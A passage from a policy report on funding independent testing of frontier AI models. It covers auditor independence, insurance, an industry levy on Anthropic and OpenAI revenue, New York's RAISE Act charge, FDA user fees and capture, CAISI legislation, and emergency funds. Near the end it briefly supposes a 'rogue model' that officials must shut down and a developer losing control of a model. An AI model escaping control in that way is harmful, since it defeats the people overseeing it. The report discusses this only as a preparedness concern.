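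Large developers can easily afford to pay for tests of their own models, but a tester that depends on them for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that auditors competing for these contracts could become rubber stamps, as they believe financial auditors did before the 2008 crisis. A legal right of access would ease testers' worry about being invited back, which affected METR's report, but it would not reduce this conflict of interest.

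To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. A regulator could go further by collecting the developer's payment and choosing the auditor itself, so that the developer could not reward a friendly report with more work.

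Insurers have a more direct interest in accurate tests, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they only care about losses they would cover. Suppose a developer has a policy that pays up to $500 million, and its model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million for society but only $500,000 for the insurer, so the insurer would pay no more than $500,000 for a test that removed the danger. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate harms better than catastrophes.

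Some insurers would prefer not to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require AI companies that sell to the government to have explicit cover for those risks. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any one payment model because there is little evidence about how the alternatives work.

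Private gifts are another possible source of funding. The EPIC Act, a bill in Congress, would create a foundation that could accept money from companies and philanthropists to support NIST's work. IFP thinks the foundation could pay for fellowships and partnerships at CAISI, while appropriations would still have to fund the core work. If OpenAI became a large donor, CAISI would be testing the models of a company that helped pay for CAISI's researchers. The foundation could refuse gifts from AI developers, but it would then lose some of its richest potential donors.

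### The size of a levy

A levy would spread the cost across the industry, so testers wouldn't depend on any one company's business. The two leading independent developers now earn so much that the rate could be very low.

Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic to have $53 billion in revenue in 2026, and OpenAI expects $35 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. That makes $88 billion together. The rate needed to raise $84 million a year is

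$84 million ÷ $88,000 million = 0.095 percent

Anthropic would pay about $51 million and OpenAI about $33 million. If they passed the whole cost on, a customer who spent $1,000 on their products would pay an extra 95 cents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports more recent revenue of about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI in the third quarter. At that pace, their combined annual revenue would be $108 billion and the rate would fall to 0.078 percent.

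A more ambitious centre would still need only a small levy. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes one that would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, much of it for highly secure computers, and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. At the top of those ranges, the levy would be about 0.18 percent a year, plus a one-time payment of 0.31 percent.

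The law would have to define revenue carefully, because companies count it differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI leaves out the cloud companies' share. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 and OpenAI records $80, so Anthropic would owe a quarter more on the same sale. Published figures can also be badly wrong. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion, when earlier reports had implied about $70 billion. Audited accounts for a completed year would be a safer basis.

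Including Google, Microsoft and Meta would lower the rate, but most of their revenue comes from products other than AI. A levy on total revenue would charge them far more than OpenAI, while a levy on AI revenue would let them decide, to some extent, how much of their income counted as AI revenue.

Taxing profits would be a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported operating losses in the third quarter, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. OpenAI's loss was $10.9 billion, so a $33 million charge would have increased it by only about 0.3%.

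Critics object that a levy would tie the testing budget to the sales of the companies being tested. This is a serious problem if the rate is fixed. At 0.095 percent, the levy would have raised only about $17 million from the two companies in 2025. If they meet the 2030 forecasts that Mint reports, it would raise between $800 million and $1 billion, roughly ten times what IFP thinks CAISI needs. The testers would also lose funding whenever their findings hurt a developer's sales.

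The government can avoid most of this by fixing the total and dividing it among developers in proportion to their revenue. If combined revenue halved, the rate would double to 0.19 percent to keep the budget the same. If OpenAI went out of business, Anthropic would owe the full $84 million, about 0.16 percent of its revenue. Only a collapse of the whole industry would seriously threaten the budget, and it would also leave fewer new models to test.

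Skilled people may be harder to find than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of the most advanced models. A sudden $84 million would fund about 185 people at IFP's cost per person, but some of the money would only raise salaries and move researchers from one testing organisation to another. Increasing the levy over several years would give the field time to train more researchers.

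### New York's charge on developers

New York will charge large developers for its AI oversight office. The amended RAISE Act requires them to cover the full cost of administering the law in "pro rata shares" (New York State Senate, 2026). A large developer that hasn't paid may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Earlier versions of the bill had no such charge, and neither does California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

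The act doesn't set a total or specify whether developers' shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. The Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, already charges virtual-currency firms for their supervision. Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know About New York's New* describes a charge with two parts. One depends on how much business the firm does, and the other divides the remaining costs equally among all firms. If the AI office cost $6 million a year and split that evenly between the two parts, each of six developers would pay $500,000 plus a share of the other $3 million based on how much business it does.

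Virtual-currency firms have needed a licence since 2015, but the legislature did not let the department charge them for supervision until 2022. The RAISE Act avoids a similar gap by including the charge from the start. The office is still very small. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

The charge covers the cost of administering the law, such as reading incident reports, but doesn't pay for a response team. Much of the testing may fall to a new centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review developers' safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. New York therefore funds oversight with a compulsory charge but relies partly on gifts for evaluation, so funding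 for evaluation may be harder to sustain.

### Medicine review fees

For more than 30 years, American drug companies have helped pay for reviews of their products. Before 1992, taxpayers alone paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines, and approval often took more than two years. The FDA had long doubted that charging companies was wise or practical, according to a history by two of its officials, Woodcock and Junod. Companies wanted faster reviews. According to the trade body BIO (2026), they accepted fees on the condition that the fees were reasonable, all the money went towards improving reviews, and the FDA committed to targets for doing them faster.

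Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act that year and has renewed it every five years since. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate the fees and the agency's targets for review times. The FDA puts its promises in a "commitment letter", and Congress then passes a law to put the agreement into effect. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* notes that Congress treats the renewal as a bill it must pass, because the agency can't do without the money.

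Drug companies have paid the FDA a fee when they apply for approval and annual fees for medicines already on the market. By 2016 the application fee was almost $2.4 million, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency doctors. The annual fees give the agency income even when few companies apply. In fiscal 2025 the FDA collected $1.458 billion, spent $1.360 billion and carried over $414 million, enough for almost four months of spending.

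The Congressional Research Service (2008) explains that Congress intended the fees to add to its own funding, not replace it. The law enforces this with conditions known as triggers. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary appropriation at or above its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. The agency must also spend a minimum amount of its appropriation on drug reviews.

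The triggers prevent deep cuts, but they don't make Congress pay for a growing workload. Fees provided 52 percent of the funding for the FDA's human drugs programme in fiscal 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*. By fiscal 2025 they made up more than 70 percent of its human drugs budget, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*. A similar rule for CAISI, with its 2026 appropriation as the minimum, would protect only $10 million a year. If a levy then paid for all the growth, developers would soon provide nearly the whole budget.

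The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months after another law in 2012. These figures come from *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1,355 products approved between 1980 and 2022. Fees can't account for the whole drop, because Congress also created quicker routes to approval for some medicines.

Other studies come closer to isolating the effect of the fees. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* summarises work by Olson, who found that fees shortened reviews, and by Carpenter and colleagues, who found that the extra staff improved the agency's performance. It is fairly clear that industry money can buy faster government reviews. It is harder to measure whether the reviews are as good. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports* say that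 standards have not fallen, but the agency has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

### Industry influence

Critics of the fees worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The FDA negotiates the fee agreements with drug companies behind closed doors, although it must also meet with patients and other members of the public. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* argues that successive agreements have made the agency and the industry more cooperative. In a recent commitment letter, the FDA promised new kinds of meetings with companies and more than 200 new review staff, and the industry praised both.

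David Graham, who had worked on drug safety at the FDA for almost 20 years, complained in *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* that the whole institution saw its job as approving drugs and pleasing industry. That is one employee's opinion, and an agency could develop such a culture without fees, since drug companies can also lobby Congress about its appropriation.

The FDA is also better protected from the companies that pay it than a private auditor is. A company pays the application fee whether or not the agency approves its drug, and it can't take the application to a more lenient regulator. The industry gains influence mainly through the negotiations over renewing the fees, when it can ask for changes to how the whole agency works. Congress could reduce that influence for AI by setting the levy itself and leaving developers out of any negotiation over what the testers do.

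Drug companies support the fees because they can't sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it. Each month of delay costs them sales, so they benefit from a well-staffed agency. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urges Congress to renew the fees well before they expire on September 30, 2027, and warns that a lapse could slow reviews. Having the country's largest business lobby support its funding puts the FDA in a strong position.

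American AI developers can release a model without waiting for CAISI, so they have much less reason to pay for faster tests. The American AI Security Act might not change this, because it limits how long reviews can take. If developers had to wait for a decision, they would have a strong reason to support funding for the reviewers, but they might also push for quick, shallow reviews.

### Writing CAISI into law

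A levy raises money from companies, but it doesn't ensure that the government spends enough on testing. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about a fifth of what he thinks the centre will need. He also proposed an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts it could hire, but withdrew that too.

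Obernolte's main argument for the bill is continuity. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes him saying it would be unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". According to Transformer, the bill would also commission a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more powers.

H.R. 9363 would not itself provide the $20 million, which would have to come from a separate appropriations bill that different committees write each year. Congress could legally pass H.R. 9363 and then appropriate only $10 million for CAISI. Congress can also fund an agency without this kind of authorisation, as it has already done with CAISI.

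An authorisation still gives CAISI's supporters a figure to cite when they ask for money, and listing the centre's tasks in law makes it harder for an administration to abandon them. To guarantee the money as well, Congress would have to provide it in the same law, as it does for some other programmes. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a multi-year appropriation, which would let the centre offer researchers longer contracts.

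A levy would also need careful drafting, because federal agencies normally have to hand the money they receive to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep it. A draft spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee, for example, would let the International Trade Administration keep and use $12 million in fees. Without a similar provision, an AI levy could raise $84 million a year and add nothing to CAISI's budget.

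A minimum budget in law would bind an administration more firmly than it would bind a later Congress, as the fight over BRIC showed. A minimum number of staff might be less useful, because if the law required 100 technical staff but pay stayed too low, CAISI might fill the posts with people who couldn't do the work. A duty to finish a competent test of every major model would be closer to what the public needs, though someone outside CAISI would have to judge whether the tests were good enough.

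Guaranteed funding can also outlast its purpose. Tests for AI models go out of date quickly, and a law that reserved $20 million a year for one type of test could keep funding that test long after it stopped being useful for newer models. The Federation of American Scientists proposes authorising its new centre for five years at first, with a GAO review after three. Reserving money for a broad purpose, such as testing the most capable models, would also let the agency replace old tests.

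Renewing a levy every few years would expose a centre that depended on it to industry pressure, just as drug companies get their best opportunity to influence the FDA when its fees are about to expire. Congress could instead make the funding permanent and review only how CAISI spends it.

### Duties to prepare for incidents

Governments could also require themselves to be ready for an AI emergency. The Federation of American Scientists wants the director of its proposed centre to be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the power to call emergency meetings of senior security officials. That would settle who gives technical advice in a crisis, but it would not show whether the arrangements work. Experience with FEMA's hazard plans suggests that requiring a plan might produce little more than a document. A law could instead require an unannounced exercise each year in which officials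 had to get a simulated rogue model shut down within a set time. The responsible agency would have to report its failures to Congress.

Exercises like this cost little, but a real incident can be expensive. A law can set money aside and release it when an official declares an emergency, so that responders don't have to wait for Congress. In 2021 Congress created such a fund for cyberattacks, with $100 million over five years. CISA can use it after the Secretary of Homeland Security declares a significant incident.

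The trigger needs to be broader than California's definition of a reportable incident, so that the fund can pay out before anyone is hurt. But a very loose trigger would let agencies use the fund for routine work. The fund could release a small amount as soon as a developer reports losing control of a model, and the rest after an official confirms the danger.

Emergency money can pay for computing power, overtime and outside specialists. It can't produce a trained team quickly, so it has to supplement regular funding. Hospitals and cities could also prepare less if they expect it to cover their losses. Congress could reduce that problem by paying a larger share of the costs for those that took part in exercises beforehand.

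If the federal government gave cities grants for AI incident response, it would probably want to stop them from cutting their own spending on it. One common rule requires recipients to keep spending at least as much of their own money as before, so that total spending rises by the full amount of the grant.

The rule works best where there is an established budget to protect. Most cities probably spend almost nothing specifically on AI incidents, so they could comply while contributing nothing. The rule could even discourage early action, since a city that started its own programme now would have to maintain that spending to qualify for a grant later, while a neighbour that waited would not. A cost share avoids this by requiring every recipient to contribute, but poor cities may be unable to afford their share. The government could ask them for a smaller share or accept staff time in place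 of cash.
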